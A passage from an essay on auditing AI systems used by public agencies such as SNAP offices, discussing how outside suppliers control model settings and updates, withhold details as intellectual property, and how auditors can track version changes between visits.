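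Outside suppliers resemble the absentee-owned corporations in Lansing and Cibola, because they may make important decisions in a head office that local informants never see. A supplier may choose the model, set its defaults and decide when to update it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that agencies sometimes refuse to release information about a system on the grounds that it is protected intellectual property, so an auditor may need access written into the supplier's contract. An expert quoted in Daily Press' *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) insists that agency officials must remain accountable, whatever the supplier did, but they can hardly be accountable for settings they don't know about.

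A supplier can also change the system between two audits. *Beyond accuracy* repeated some of its tests about five months later, using a model name that didn't guarantee the same version, so it couldn't separate the effects of its settings from changes over time. An auditor should record the model version, instructions and thresholds at each visit, and keep a set of old claims to run through every new version. If the recommendations on those claims change while the staff and rules stay the same, the supplier has changed how the office decides, even if no one there noticed.
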